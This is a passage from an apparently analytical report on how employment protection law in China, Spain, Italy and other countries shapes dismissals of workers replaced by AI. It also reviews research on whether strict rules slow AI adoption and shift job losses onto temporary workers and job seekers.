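Chinese employers have two main routes for dismissing staff whose work has gone. Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law covers individual dismissals after a "major change in objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform, if the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The employer gives 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay. Article 41 covers layoffs of at least 20 people or 10% of staff, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the article's grounds include "major technological innovation". The employer must first try to change the affected employees' contracts, then explain the situation to the union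 or all staff, listen to their views and report its plan to the labour authorities. It does not need the authorities' approval.

Severance for a lawful dismissal is a month's pay per year of service, so each agent would receive four months' pay, more than the legal minimum in the other three countries. If the dismissal is unlawful, the severance doubles. A worker can also ask for the job back, but this is hard to get when the post no longer exists.

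#### The Beijing and Hangzhou rulings

Liu started collecting map data by hand for a Beijing technology company in 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection with AI and closed his department. Late that year it dismissed him under Article 40(3). An arbitration panel found the dismissal unlawful, two courts agreed, and the city's labour bureau published the case in December 2025.

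The panel relied on Beijing guidelines that limit "objective circumstances" to changes an employer could neither foresee nor control. Chen and Qin, in *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them*, give natural disasters, shifts in government policy and forced relocations as examples. The company chose to adopt AI to stay competitive, which the panel treated as an ordinary business risk that the employer should bear. The company also could not show that it had tried to agree new terms with Liu. It owed him double severance, or roughly 31 months' pay for 15 and a half years' service, unless a cap for high earners applied.

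This reasoning is not specific to AI, so a company that bought any other labour-saving machine would fail the same test. The panel counted competition among the normal risks of business, which weakens the argument that a company has little choice once its competitors have automated.

In Hangzhou, a worker named Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the answers of AI language models. His employer decided that AI could do the checking and offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan. When he refused, the company dismissed him. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published the case on 28 April 2026, upheld a ruling that the dismissal was unlawful. It found that the company had neither suffered a major change of circumstances nor shown that the contract was impossible to perform, and that a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

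Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* reports an award of more than 260,000 yuan. The company had already offered Zhou 311,695 yuan when it dismissed him, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). The award was probably in addition to that sum, since the arbitration panel had backed his claim for additional compensation, but neither article explains how the two figures are related.

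In a third case, from Guangzhou, a technology company paid a graphic designer 41,000 yuan when AI took over his work. The court ordered it to pay another 35,000, bringing the total to nearly twice the original payment, as reported in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

#### How far other courts must follow them

None of these rulings binds courts across China. The Beijing and Hangzhou authorities published theirs as "typical cases", examples meant to guide later decisions. The Supreme People's Court also issues typical cases, using them to convey judicial policy because formal interpretations take longer to write, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People’s Court Typical Cases*. The Beijing and Hangzhou cases come from city-level bodies and have less authority, but a local employer would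 be unwise to ignore them. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) reports growing calls for a comprehensive AI law and says the State Council, China's cabinet, is working on legislation.

#### Whether China bans AI layoffs

China has not banned AI layoffs, despite headlines such as The Next Web's. Ubergizmo's *No, China did not ban AI layoffs* (2026) says that the Hangzhou court rejected only one legal ground for one dismissal. The company with 500 agents could still use Article 41, which expressly lists technological innovation as a ground for mass layoffs. Liu's and Zhou's cases were decided under Article 40(3), so they do not settle how a court would treat a properly conducted mass layoff.

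Liu, Zhou and the Guangzhou designer all received money rather than their old jobs. But *The New York Times* read the rulings more broadly in *China Wants A.I. to Flourish, but Not at the Expense of Jobs*, reporting that courts had made employers responsible for keeping redundant workers on the payroll.

These amounts would deter few companies. An agent earning 10,000 yuan a month would get 40,000 in a lawful dismissal and 80,000 in an unlawful one, so breaking the law would cost the company an extra 20 million yuan for all 500 agents. With the 5% discount rate and 10% quit rate from the insurance example, eight months' severance is worth paying if AI saves more than 1.2 months' pay per agent each year (8 × 0.15), or 10% of an agent's salary. Legal costs and the chance of reinstatement would raise that threshold somewhat, but many AI systems would probably still save more than that.

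Enforcement is also weak. Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the Chinese state lacks the capacity to enforce its labour laws rigorously and has little interest in doing so. Some employers are open about their plans to replace workers with AI. Workers' Daily's *'AI Employees' Are More Useful* describes a data developer in finance whose company announced that it would dismiss half his department because AI had basically mastered the work.

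### Spanish and Italian rulings

Spanish employers can dismiss staff for economic, technical, organisational or production reasons, but in 2019 a labour court in Las Palmas ruled against a company that had replaced an employee with software bots. According to CEMICAL, a Catalan labour-relations body, the judge distinguished between giving workers a new tool and having the tool do the whole job. The company's only justification was that bots made it more competitive by cutting labour costs, and the judge did not accept this as fair cause.

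That reasoning would rule out most AI replacements, but it came from a single first-instance judge. Jurado Segovia (2020), in *Robotización/automatización y despido objetivo por causas técnicas (Art. 52 c ET)*, notes that the judge assumed from the start that robots would destroy a great many jobs. That is a forecast about the whole economy, so it does not help much to decide whether one company had a valid reason to dismiss one person.

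The Tribunal de Instancia de Bilbao took a more practical approach in *Sentencia 252/2026* (July 2026). A maker of industrial furnaces had dismissed a draughtsman in October 2025, saying that AI and new design software had absorbed his work. In the dismissal letter, it compared his salary of 29,871 euros with 4,725 euros a year for three software licences. But colleagues testified that they barely used the software and had only run pilots. The technical report on the company's use of AI dated from June 2026, months after the dismissal. Internal documents from August 2025 showed that managers wanted to remove certain workers for their "characteristics and attitudes" and use AI as the pretext.

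The judge ruled the dismissal unfair, which in Spain means the employer must reinstate the worker or pay 33 days' wages per year of service instead of 20. The company lost because it could not prove that AI had replaced the draughtsman when it dismissed him. An employer that could document a working AI system would have a better case, but the Bilbao judge would still have expected it to show that keeping the post endangered the business, a much stricter test than a German court would apply.

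Italian courts have been more favourable to employers. In 2016 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, held that a company may dismiss someone to become more efficient or profitable, even if it is not in financial trouble, as long as the reorganisation is real. The employer must also show that it had no other suitable post. In November 2025 a Rome court upheld the dismissal of a graphic designer whose employer was restructuring in a financial crisis and had begun using AI tools for design work. Because the company was in difficulty, the ruling gives less support to a profitable employer that only wants to save on salaries.

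### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems that help make decisions about workers, but it does not forbid employers to replace workers with AI. If the company used software to rank its 500 agents and choose 300 to dismiss, that software would count as high-risk, and the company would need human oversight and records of how the system ran. A customer-service chatbot would not count as high-risk merely because it made the agents redundant.

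EU data protection law also bars employers, in principle, from leaving a decision with legal effects entirely to software. In *Inteligencia artificial y reestructuraciones (suspensivas y extintivas) de la plantilla*, Beltran de Heredia Ruiz (2026) applies this rule to dismissals and thinks its exception for decisions necessary for a contract could extend to ending one. Even then, the worker can give their side, contest the result and ask for a person to review it, and that review has to be more than a formality. An agent could use these rules to challenge how the company chose whom to dismiss, but they would not help if it closed the whole department.

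### Leaving by agreement

Employers can avoid much of this procedure if staff agree to go. Unemployment benefits partly determine how attractive an offer to leave is. According to Georgieff, a French worker who leaves through a mutual termination gets the same benefits as a dismissed worker. In Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom, a worker who agrees to leave may face a waiting period or reduced payments. In Spain and Italy, such a worker normally gets no benefits, so an employer would have to offer more or go through a formal dismissal.

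France also allows collective voluntary departures. The company signs an agreement with unions, officials validate it, and employees who volunteer leave with at least the statutory severance. The company needs no economic reason, but if too few people volunteer, it cannot dismiss others to reach its target. Departures labelled voluntary can still fall under the EU directive on collective redundancies, because terminations that the employer initiates count towards its threshold once there are at least five actual redundancies.

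American companies commonly offer severance in exchange for a promise not to sue. In a group programme, workers aged 40 or over must have 45 days to consider the offer before they give up age-discrimination claims, and another seven to change their minds. In China, an employer that proposes a mutual termination still owes ordinary severance. Each support agent would therefore receive at least four months' pay and could reasonably hold out for closer to the eight months due for an unlawful dismissal. The Beijing and Hangzhou rulings strengthen the agents' position even if none of them goes to court.

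Strict dismissal protection for older workers can encourage companies to offer them early retirement. About two-fifths of OECD countries reduce or remove this protection above a certain age. In France, the Netherlands and Sweden, more people leave their jobs once it ends, which suggests it had been keeping some of them in work. An employer that can wait may therefore pay a 63-year-old to retire early, or delay dismissal until it becomes cheaper.

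## Whether strict protection slows AI adoption or redirects it

An employer facing months of consultation and a large severance bill might decide not to buy an AI system at all. Many systems pay off only after a company reorganises work around them, which often means moving or dismissing people. If so, firing costs make the technology more expensive to use, and firms in countries with strict protection will use less of it.

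Other economists predict the opposite. Hiring a worker who is hard to dismiss is a long-term commitment, which an employer can avoid by buying a machine instead. An employer that already has such workers can look for technology that makes them more productive. Strict rules would then change which technology firms choose, and could speed up automation.

### AI use and the rules on collective dismissals

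The most direct evidence that strict dismissal rules slow AI adoption comes from *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (Canton, 2026), a paper from the European Commission's research department. It matched a 2025 Eurobarometer survey of nearly 15,000 firms in Europe and beyond with the OECD's scores for dismissal rules, and found less AI use where the rules were stricter. The survey recorded whether each firm used AI and several other technologies.

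*Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* (2026), Canton's summary for a Dutch economics journal, reports that a one-unit rise in the score for collective dismissals goes with a 9.5-percentage-point lower probability that a firm uses AI. That is a large difference, given that only about 13% of Dutch firms used AI. The difference remains after Canton allows for productivity, sector, firm size, exports and how easily firms say they can find skilled staff.

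The difference for cloud computing is only 1.9 points, which could be chance. Canton's explanation is that a firm can move its files to the cloud without changing anyone's job, whereas AI usually requires it to reassign tasks. But the estimate for digital security is 9.9 points, slightly larger than for AI, and better security software rarely makes anyone redundant. Countries with strict protection may simply have more firms that are behind on technology in general.

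The pattern by firm size fits the firing-cost explanation better. AI use rises with firm size everywhere, but it rises faster where dismissal is easier, so the gap between countries is widest among large firms, which are the most likely to face collective-dismissal procedures. Start-ups, which have few existing jobs to reorganise, were 17 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar firms.

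Canton also built a model of why this might happen. In the model, each firm compares what it would gain from a technology with the cost of adopting it, including the cost of restructuring its workforce. The higher the restructuring cost, the more productive a firm must be for adoption to be worthwhile. Some adopters expand their workforce and others shrink it. If restructuring costs rise with firm size, even a very productive large firm may be better off not adopting.

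None of this proves that dismissal rules cause the gap. The regression includes 12,096 firms, but all firms in a country have the same score, so the rules vary only between countries. Denmark and the United States also differ from Italy in many ways besides labour law, and Canton describes the result as an association.

### Comparing industries within a country

Comparing industries within the same country reduces this problem. If dismissal rules matter, they should matter most in industries with high worker turnover. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in 24 industries across 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. They classified the industries by American turnover rates because European rates could reflect European dismissal rules.

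Cette and colleagues found that strict employment protection was associated with less AI use in high-turnover industries. A one-standard-deviation rise in the combined measure of strictness and turnover was associated with a fall of about half a standard deviation in both overall AI use and the share of firms using three or more AI technologies. They found no clear link with the share of firms using no AI. Strict rules therefore seem to limit how extensively firms use AI more than whether they use it at all. This pattern would arise if employers ran AI pilots but put off reorganising their departments.

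The method removes everything a country's industries have in common, including any effect that dismissal rules have on all of them equally. It can therefore show that strictness widens the gap between industries, but not how much strictness lowers a country's total AI use.

Staff training and in-house IT expertise were also among the best predictors of AI use, and Cette and colleagues note that job protection can encourage firms to train people. Strict rules could therefore discourage AI use by making reorganisation expensive, but also encourage it by leading firms to train their staff. The Eurostat survey behind the study lists eight possible reasons for not using AI, such as cost, privacy and lack of expertise. Dismissal rules are not among them, so employers could not say whether those rules mattered.

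Workers' reports raise a further doubt. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) found that generative AI use at work ranged from under 3% to 25% across 35 European countries, and was higher where workplaces were more digital and offered more training. It could not detect any effect on the tasks workers said they did. If most firms have added AI without reorganising jobs, they have had few restructuring costs to avoid. Alternatively, employers in strict countries may have avoided the uses that would require reorganisation, and the result on three or more technologies is tentative evidence for this.

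### What large companies pay to cut staff

The averages used earlier for the claims clerk, 7 months' pay in the United States and 31 in Germany, come from company accounts. Coatanlem and Coste examined about 250 restructuring plans by listed companies, each involving more than 100 layoffs. For each one, they looked for the amount the company had set aside for staff and divided it by the number of jobs cut and by average pay.

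The clearest example is Infineon, a German chipmaker. In May 2024 it announced 500 job cuts in Germany and later reported 140 million euros in restructuring costs, or 280,000 euros per job. Its average salary was 67,000 euros, so each job cut cost about 50 months' pay.

| Country | Average cost per job cut, in months' pay | Plans used |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 63 | 12 |
| Italy | 52 | 16 |
| France | 38 | 15 |
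| Germany | 31 | 18 |
| Netherlands | 31 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 13 |
| Sweden | 10 | 16 |
| United States | 7 | 22 |
| Denmark | 3.3 | 10 |
| Switzerland | 2.5 | A handful over 25 years |

The data are weakest for Denmark and Switzerland, the two countries with the lowest restructuring costs. The Danish average includes plans for which companies reported no restructuring cost, including two at the drug maker Novo Nordisk that covered 2,300 jobs. If those companies recorded the cost elsewhere in their accounts, the Danish figure is too low. The Swiss figure relies heavily on two global plans at the bank UBS, in which Switzerland accounted for perhaps a third of the jobs. American companies do not publish average pay, so Coatanlem and Coste estimated it at 1.5 times the median.

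The high figures also need care, because they far exceed what the law requires. At half a month's pay per year of service, the usual German starting point, a worker would need 62 years in the job to reach 31 months. At Spain's 20 days' pay per year, reaching 63 months would take more than 90 years. Large companies pay well above the minimum to get unions and staff to agree. In Spain, the phone company Vodafone paid 157 months' pay per job, while Holaluz, a small energy company, paid 2. Coatanlem and Coste say that several of their averages exceed what they have seen in business, such as the 24 to 30 months typical for Italy.

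A mid-sized German insurer might therefore pay much less than 31 months. If it could settle for 10 months, dismissing the claims clerk in the earlier example would be worthwhile even with a 10% quit rate. The averages are for big companies with long-serving staff, where Canton also found the widest gaps in AI use.

### Inventing AI and using it

Coatanlem and Coste are mainly interested in whether Europe develops new technology, not in whether its insurers use it. They start from the fact that ambitious projects usually fail. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of failure, and the company would have to dismiss everyone on it if it failed. The expected dismissal cost per person is about 25 months' salary at German costs and under 6 at American costs. For a safe project with a 10% chance of failure, the figures are about 3 months and less than 1. High firing costs can therefore make the ambitious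 project unprofitable while barely affecting the safe one.

*Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation* presented an earlier model that applied the same reasoning to the slow spread of information technology in Europe after the mid-1990s. In that model, the risk came from using the technology, because a firm that adopted it might do badly and have to lay off staff. Whether this applies to AI depends on how firms adopt it. A company that trains its own model and hires a team around it takes this kind of risk. An insurer that subscribes to another company's claims software takes less of it, because it can cancel the subscription.

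To support their argument, Coatanlem and Coste compare restructuring costs with business spending on technology and biotech research, which ranges from 0.1% of GDP in Italy to 3% in Switzerland. They also point to Denmark, where private research spending rose sharply after the country reformed its labour market. These comparisons have the same weakness as Canton's and cover fewer countries.

### The dispute over loosening rules for high earners

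Coatanlem and Coste propose loosening dismissal rules for high earners only. Engineers and researchers on risky projects tend to be well paid and can usually find other work, so the change would cut the cost of failure on those projects, where it matters most, and leave most workers' protection unchanged. Coatanlem and Coste cannot test this with their data, because companies rarely report what they pay to dismiss different kinds of staff. The proposal would probably not affect a claims clerk on an ordinary salary, but well-paid lawyers and programmers would lose protection just as employers began to have a reason to replace them, since AI can also do many of their tasks.

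Works in Progress' *Why Europe doesn’t have a Tesla* (2026) argues more broadly for Danish-style flexicurity. It accepts that strict rules suit industries that improve a little each year, since companies can train people who will stay for decades. European carmakers became very good at petrol engines this way and then struggled with electric cars.

The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) rejects the OECD's suggestion that strict dismissal rules could be a key reason for Europe's lag in high technology. TUAC attributes America's lead in AI investment to its venture capital, universities, public research funding and large single market. It adds that countries with very different levels of job protection often have similarly low AI investment, which it would not expect if protection were the main obstacle.

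Coatanlem and Coste estimate that returns on European venture capital funds were about five percentage points a year below American ones. They think firing costs are part of the reason, because the large companies that might buy a start-up face them too. If so, scarce capital would be a result of strict rules and not a rival explanation. But fragmented markets could also lower returns, and neither side has data that separate the two causes. Like TUAC, Coatanlem and Coste have a stake in the answer, since their study was supported by a foundation that Coste belongs to and that promotes disruptive innovation.

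Kleinknecht argues in *How structural reforms of labor markets contribute to a productivity crisis* that protection can also help innovation, because people who fear for their jobs hide what they know about doing the work more efficiently. This could matter a lot for AI, since an insurer setting up a claims system needs its clerks to explain the unusual cases. Kleinknecht cites studies of German and Italian firms in which productivity grew more slowly at the firms that relied most on flexible labour. Henseke's survey partly fits this view. In jobs where AI could do much of the work, workers were more likely to use it where employees had more influence over how the work was organised.

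### When firing costs favour machines

Fornino and Manera (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, explain why strict employment protection could lead to more automation. In their model, they assume that robots can do everything a worker does, and more cheaply. Firms still employ people because demand rises and falls, and they can hire and dismiss people quickly, while robots are expensive to install and remove. If dismissal becomes expensive, people lose that advantage over robots.

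Suppose an insurer gets extra claims for four months each winter. A clerk on 60,000 euros a year would cost 20,000 for those months, while a machine that the insurer has to pay for all year would cost 40,000. The insurer would hire the clerk, even though the machine would be cheaper for year-round work. If dismissing the clerk in spring cost more than 20,000 euros, it would buy the machine instead. A fixed-term contract would avoid the dismissal cost, so this effect depends on the rules for temporary work as well as those for dismissal.

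Vatiero and Zaninotto (2025) studied about 10,450 Italian firms and found that those investing more in automation also used more non-standard contracts. This may be because firms automate their steady work and hire temporary staff for peaks in workload.

In Fornino and Manera's model, strict rules can slow replacement at first and increase it in the long run. They can also make replacement start earlier when robot prices fall gradually, because a firm that finds it costly to cut many jobs at once may buy robots early and reduce its workforce in stages.

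The long-run part of the argument is weaker for AI than for robots. In the model, people keep their jobs only because robots are slow and costly to adjust, whereas an insurer can often pay for AI by the month or by the claim. Four months of the same system would then cost about 13,000 euros, less than the clerk would cost even if firing were free, so the job would be lost under either strict or flexible labour rules. Integration costs make real AI systems less flexible than this, but probably still more flexible than a welding robot.

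Companies also automate to avoid what economists call holdup. Once a company has bought equipment it cannot resell, workers who are hard to replace can demand a larger share of the profits. Automating their work removes that risk. In *Institutions, Holdup, and Automation*, Presidente (2023) found more investment in industrial robots in countries with labour-friendly institutions, especially in industries where equipment that cannot be resold is a large cost.

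*Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022) examined dismissal law in the United States and 18 European countries. It found that robot numbers grew more slowly between 2006 and 2016 where workers had more protection, except in the most capital-intensive industries. Limits on the grounds for dismissal accounted for the slower growth, while purely procedural rules had no clear link to it.

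The studies disagree about the average effect of strict rules on robot adoption, but they agree that strict rules favour it most where a firm has a lot of money tied up in equipment. An office such as a claims department has little equipment beyond desks and computers. If AI follows the same pattern as robots, strict rules are more likely to slow its adoption in offices than to speed it up.

Employment rules can also affect what firms use technology for. *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption* (Manera and Uccioli, 2024) studied manufacturers in 18 European countries between 2000 and 2016, when Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Sweden made temporary contracts much easier to use. After these reforms, the share of innovating firms that introduced new products rose by 10 percentage points, and the share that only changed their production methods fell by the same amount,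 or about a third. The total amount of innovation hardly changed.

Firms often adopt new production methods to cut labour costs, so they seem to have put more effort into saving labour when their access to temporary staff was limited. The AI equivalent might be a tool that lets ten permanent clerks settle as many claims as fifteen could without it. The ten would keep their jobs, but the firm would have five fewer posts to fill as it grew. The study does not show what easier dismissal would do, because the reforms concerned temporary contracts and protection for permanent staff barely changed. If the effect also works in reverse, Spain's 2022 limits on temporary contracts should have pushed firms towards labour-saving technology.

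### Denmark, Belgium and Estonia

At the extremes, national adoption rates fit the prediction that strict employment protection slows AI adoption. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 42% of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, the highest share in the EU. The EU average was 20%, and the share in Italy, where protection is among the strictest, was 16.4%.

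Denmark may lead mainly because it has many well-equipped firms with educated staff. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found that Danish firms were more likely to use AI if they were larger, more digital or had more university graduates. Dismissal law cannot explain these differences, because all the firms face the same law. Flexicurity could still help, since in the theoretical model in *Employment Protection versus Flexicurity* (Lommerud and Straume, 2008), it always increased a unionised firm's incentive to adopt new technology.

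Belgium is the most useful counterexample to the idea that strict protection slows AI adoption. Cette and colleagues list it with Sweden, Denmark and Finland as the countries where more than 20% of firms used at least three AI technologies in 2025. Dismissing workers in Belgium can be very expensive. Works in Progress reports that when Audi closed its Brussels factory, it agreed to spend 610 million euros on severance, more than 200,000 euros per employee. One car factory does not show what an ordinary Belgian firm would pay, but high firing costs have not kept Belgian firms from adopting AI.

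Estonia's rules on individual dismissals are among the loosest in Europe, yet fewer than 10% of its firms used three or more AI technologies, as in Italy, France and Greece.

The United States has the loosest rules of all, but it doesn't settle whether strict protection slows AI adoption, because its adoption ranking depends on the survey. In Canton's data it comes second to Denmark. Pulito and colleagues cite Census Bureau figures that put AI use at 5–6% of American firms in 2024, and a survey of senior executives in which 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used it. Surveys differ in how they define AI use and which firms they include, and these choices affect measured adoption by more than most of the gaps between countries.

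### How long a delay

Strict dismissal rules probably reduce AI use somewhat, mainly at large firms and mainly in how deeply they use it. The share of EU firms using AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, or about six points a year. At that pace, the 9.5-point gap that Canton found for a one-unit difference in the strictness of the rules would amount to a delay of roughly 19 months. The delay due to dismissal rules is shorter if other national differences account for part of the gap, but it could be longer between the strictest and loosest countries.

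Most firms that adopted AI later have not yet saved many jobs by doing so, since more than 90% of firms in the executives' survey reported no material effect on employment so far. Dismissing workers is cheap in Denmark, but Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) found in *Prompting Change* that Danish firms using AI had cut back on hiring rather than letting more people go.

Slower AI adoption is one of the few ways in which strict employment protection could help people who are looking for a job, because a firm that has not yet adopted AI still needs new clerks.

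## Why temporary workers and job seekers bear more of the adjustment

An employer that needs fewer people has a reason to start with those who are cheapest to let go. Where the law protects permanent staff much better than temporary staff, those are likely to be temporary workers, who may not be the people whose work AI does best.

Suppose the insurer's claims department has 100 posts. Permanent clerks fill 80, workers on one-year fixed-term contracts fill 12, agency workers fill five and freelancers fill three. They all do the same job. A new AI system lets 70 people handle all the claims.

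The insurer first lets the 12 fixed-term contracts expire, which costs it little and needs no justification. It then ends the agency assignments and stops giving work to the freelancers, so 20 people are gone within a year. It cuts the other ten posts by not replacing permanent clerks who leave. If 10% of them leave each year, the department is down to 70 after about 15 months without any dismissals. The 20 people who lost their work made up a fifth of the staff but took two-thirds of the cuts, and the rest fell on ten applicants whom the insurer would otherwise have hired.

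In practice these steps overlap, and a hiring freeze can start on the first day. The insurer lets permanent staff go last because their dismissals cost the most. If the department needed only 40 people, attrition would take about six and a half years, and the insurer would have a much stronger reason to pay for dismissals. An American insurer has less reason to follow this order because the law gives its permanent clerks little more protection than its temporary ones.

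### What happens when a contract ends

Georgieff reports that about a fifth of OECD countries with available data restrict ending a fixed-term contract at its end date, and that these restrictions are light. France, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain, for example, require severance pay, and Portugal also requires notice. The employer does not have to give a reason, so the worker can contest the decision only on grounds of discrimination.

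A fixed-term worker is usually at least as hard to dismiss before the contract's end date as a permanent worker, and in about a third of countries is harder to dismiss. In Estonia, an employer that ends a fixed-term contract early for economic reasons owes the worker wages for the rest of the term. A fixed-term clerk can therefore be safer from dismissal halfway through the contract than a permanent colleague, but have almost no protection when the contract ends.

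In about a quarter of OECD countries, employers can use a string of very short contracts at almost no cost, so they hardly have to wait for a temporary worker's contract to end. In Mexico and Latvia, this leaves a wide gap in protection between temporary workers and permanent staff, whose protection is fairly strict.

### Spain and France after 2008

A wide gap in protection can raise unemployment across a whole country, as the 2008 financial crisis showed. Just before the crisis, unemployment was around 8% in both France and Spain. By the end of 2009, it was about 10% in France and 19% in Spain. In *Two-Tier Labor Markets in the Great Recession*, Bentolila, Cahuc and colleagues (2010) estimated how much of the difference came from employment protection.

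France and Spain had almost equally strict rules on paper, with overall OECD scores of 3.0 and 3.1, but the rules worked very differently in practice. French employers could use temporary contracts only in nine listed situations, while the Spanish authorities hardly checked employers' reasons for using them. Spanish firms that went to court over a dismissal lost about three cases in four, so many admitted at once that the dismissal was unfair and paid the higher severance. About a third of Spanish employees were on temporary contracts, compared with just under 15% in France.

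Temporary jobs accounted for all of the net job losses in both countries. Spain lost 1.38 million temporary jobs but 1.33 million jobs overall, because the number of other jobs rose slightly. France lost 324,000 temporary jobs and 277,000 jobs overall.

To isolate the effect of employment protection rules, Bentolila and colleagues modelled a firm that must decide, when a temporary contract ends, whether to make the worker permanent or let them go. The firm demands more of a temporary worker at that point than of a permanent one, because letting the temporary worker go costs nothing. Higher firing costs for permanent staff widen this difference and send more temporary workers back to unemployment instead of into permanent jobs.

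The model matched Spain and France reasonably well before and during the recession. When Bentolila and colleagues simulated Spain's recession with French rules, unemployment rose by 4.05 percentage points instead of 7.43, or about 45% less. By the time they published the final version (Bentolila, Cahuc and colleagues, 2012), Spanish unemployment had reached 23%, and their estimate was still about 45%.

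That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. It drops to about 20% if benefits and firing costs fall along with wages in the recession, although Spanish real wages were rising. "French rules" also combines lower firing costs with a cut in the share of new hires on temporary contracts, from Spain's 91% to France's 85%. Changing only the firing costs has a much smaller effect. Spain's share of temporary hires was high partly because of its large construction industry, which lost over a third of its jobs in two years, so some of the damage the model attributes to employment law may have come from the building bust.

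Under French rules, firms would also have dismissed more permanent staff at first, and unemployment would have overshot by about two percentage points before extra hiring brought it down. That later hiring is less certain with AI, because employers recruit again after a recession but would not recruit for tasks that AI has permanently taken over. In that case, narrowing the gap in protection between permanent and temporary contracts would spread the losses more evenly without necessarily reducing them.

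### What restricting temporary contracts achieved

Portugal in 2009, Italy in 2018 and Spain in 2022 tried to narrow the gap by restricting temporary contracts. The studies Georgieff reviews suggest all three reforms reduced temporary employment, generally raised permanent employment and had little effect on total employment. Even so, 15–16% of employees in these countries were still on temporary contracts in 2024, compared with 12% across the OECD's EU members. In 2023 Italy again let employers use temporary contracts for more than a year for any technical, organisational or production need.

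Spain's reform did more to change contract types than to make jobs last longer. Felgueroso, García-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Does limiting temporary work improve employment stability?*, studied more than 177,000 mostly young people entering the labour market. The share who started on a permanent contract rose by about 40 percentage points. But ordinary permanent jobs became about 100 days shorter on average, and the share lasting at least a year fell from about 75% to under 60%.

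To isolate the reform's effect, Felgueroso and colleagues compared provinces that had used temporary contracts unusually heavily for their mix of industries with provinces that had not. The reform closed 87% of the gap between the two groups in access to permanent contracts, but only 40% of the gap in how long first jobs lasted and 14% of the gap in earnings from those jobs.

In Spain, permanent contracts now cover many unstable jobs that used to be temporary. These contracts are also cheap to end early on. Probation can last six months, and a worker unfairly dismissed after one year would get about a month's pay, based on 33 days' pay per year of service. If AI led a Spanish insurer to cut staff, its newest permanent clerks would probably be the next to lose their jobs after the temporary ones. Employers do not seem to have used these low dismissal costs so far, since the share of new entrants'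 permanent jobs that end in dismissal has not risen.

The reform may also have helped workers prepare for AI by encouraging employers to train them. *Restricting Temporary Contracts Increases Firm-Provided Training* (Adrjan, Jessen and Victoria Lanzón, 2026) analysed 3.1 million online job adverts. Occupations that had relied more on temporary contracts shifted towards permanent hiring, and employers advertised more training in them. An employer that expects a clerk to stay has more reason to teach them to work with an AI system.

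### Temporary staff in AI-exposed work

Office employers may have few temporary workers to let go. In late 2025, only 5% of employees in Spanish banking and insurance had temporary contracts, according to Randstad Research's *Mercado de trabajo en el sector de banca y seguros* (2026). That was about a third of the share among all Spanish employees a year earlier. If a claims department with 95 permanent clerks and five temporary ones let the temporary clerks go and stopped replacing permanent clerks who left, it would need almost three years to shrink to 70 at 10% annual attrition. Job seekers would bear five-sixths of the cuts, because 25 of the 30 lost jobs would be vacancies left unfilled.

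This count probably misses many people who do work for banks and insurers but are on another company's payroll. A bank that buys customer service from a call-centre company can reduce its order without dismissing anybody, leaving the call-centre company to decide what to do with its staff. There seem to be no figures on outsourced or agency staff in AI-exposed occupations that are comparable across countries.

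Uncertainty about AI could increase temporary hiring for a while. In many countries, an insurer that expects software to handle most claims within three years could hire a clerk for those three years, since limits on successive fixed-term contracts average 41 months across the OECD. In Spain, the insurer would have to show that its need was temporary, so it would have to either risk a permanent contract or hire nobody.

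### AI effects by contract type

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured AI's effects on permanent and temporary workers separately. Meng and Chen (2026) explain in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that American public data cannot settle the question because they do not record contract renewals. If a department has fewer young people than before, the employer may have stopped recruiting or let contracts lapse.

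The closest evidence is a French study by Palladino and colleagues, which Meng and Chen cite. It reports less hiring and fewer terminations among young people in jobs highly exposed to AI, which is consistent with a hiring freeze. But it covers only permanent contracts, so it leaves out the fixed-term workers who would be expected to lose their jobs first.

Firms in the United States also seem to be reducing employment by hiring less, and payroll records there show weaker employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which found that junior employment fell at firms adopting AI mainly because of slower hiring rather than more departures. American employers can dismiss almost anyone, so strict dismissal law cannot be the main reason. AI may be better at the tasks that firms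 give to beginners. A fall in junior hiring in Europe is therefore weak evidence that labour-market dualism is the cause.

Meng and Chen found that, compared with older workers and less exposed industries, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in AI-exposed industries fell by about 20% where union membership was above the median and 15% where it was below. This fits the idea of protected insiders, but median union membership was only 4.9% of employees, and Meng and Chen treat the comparison as descriptive.

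Part-time jobs may also be more vulnerable. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that the part-time share of American employment fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each standard deviation of AI exposure. However, part-time jobs are often permanent, and the share would also fall if part-time workers moved to full-time hours.

### Age, sex and country of birth

Seniority rules in Swedish dismissal law give employers an incentive to let recent recruits go first. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) found that by early 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. Employment of people over 50 had risen 1.3%. Lodefalk and colleagues suggest that the seniority rules may partly explain this. The rules cover both more and less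 exposed occupations, so they could not have produced the gap alone, but they could have steered cuts towards younger staff.

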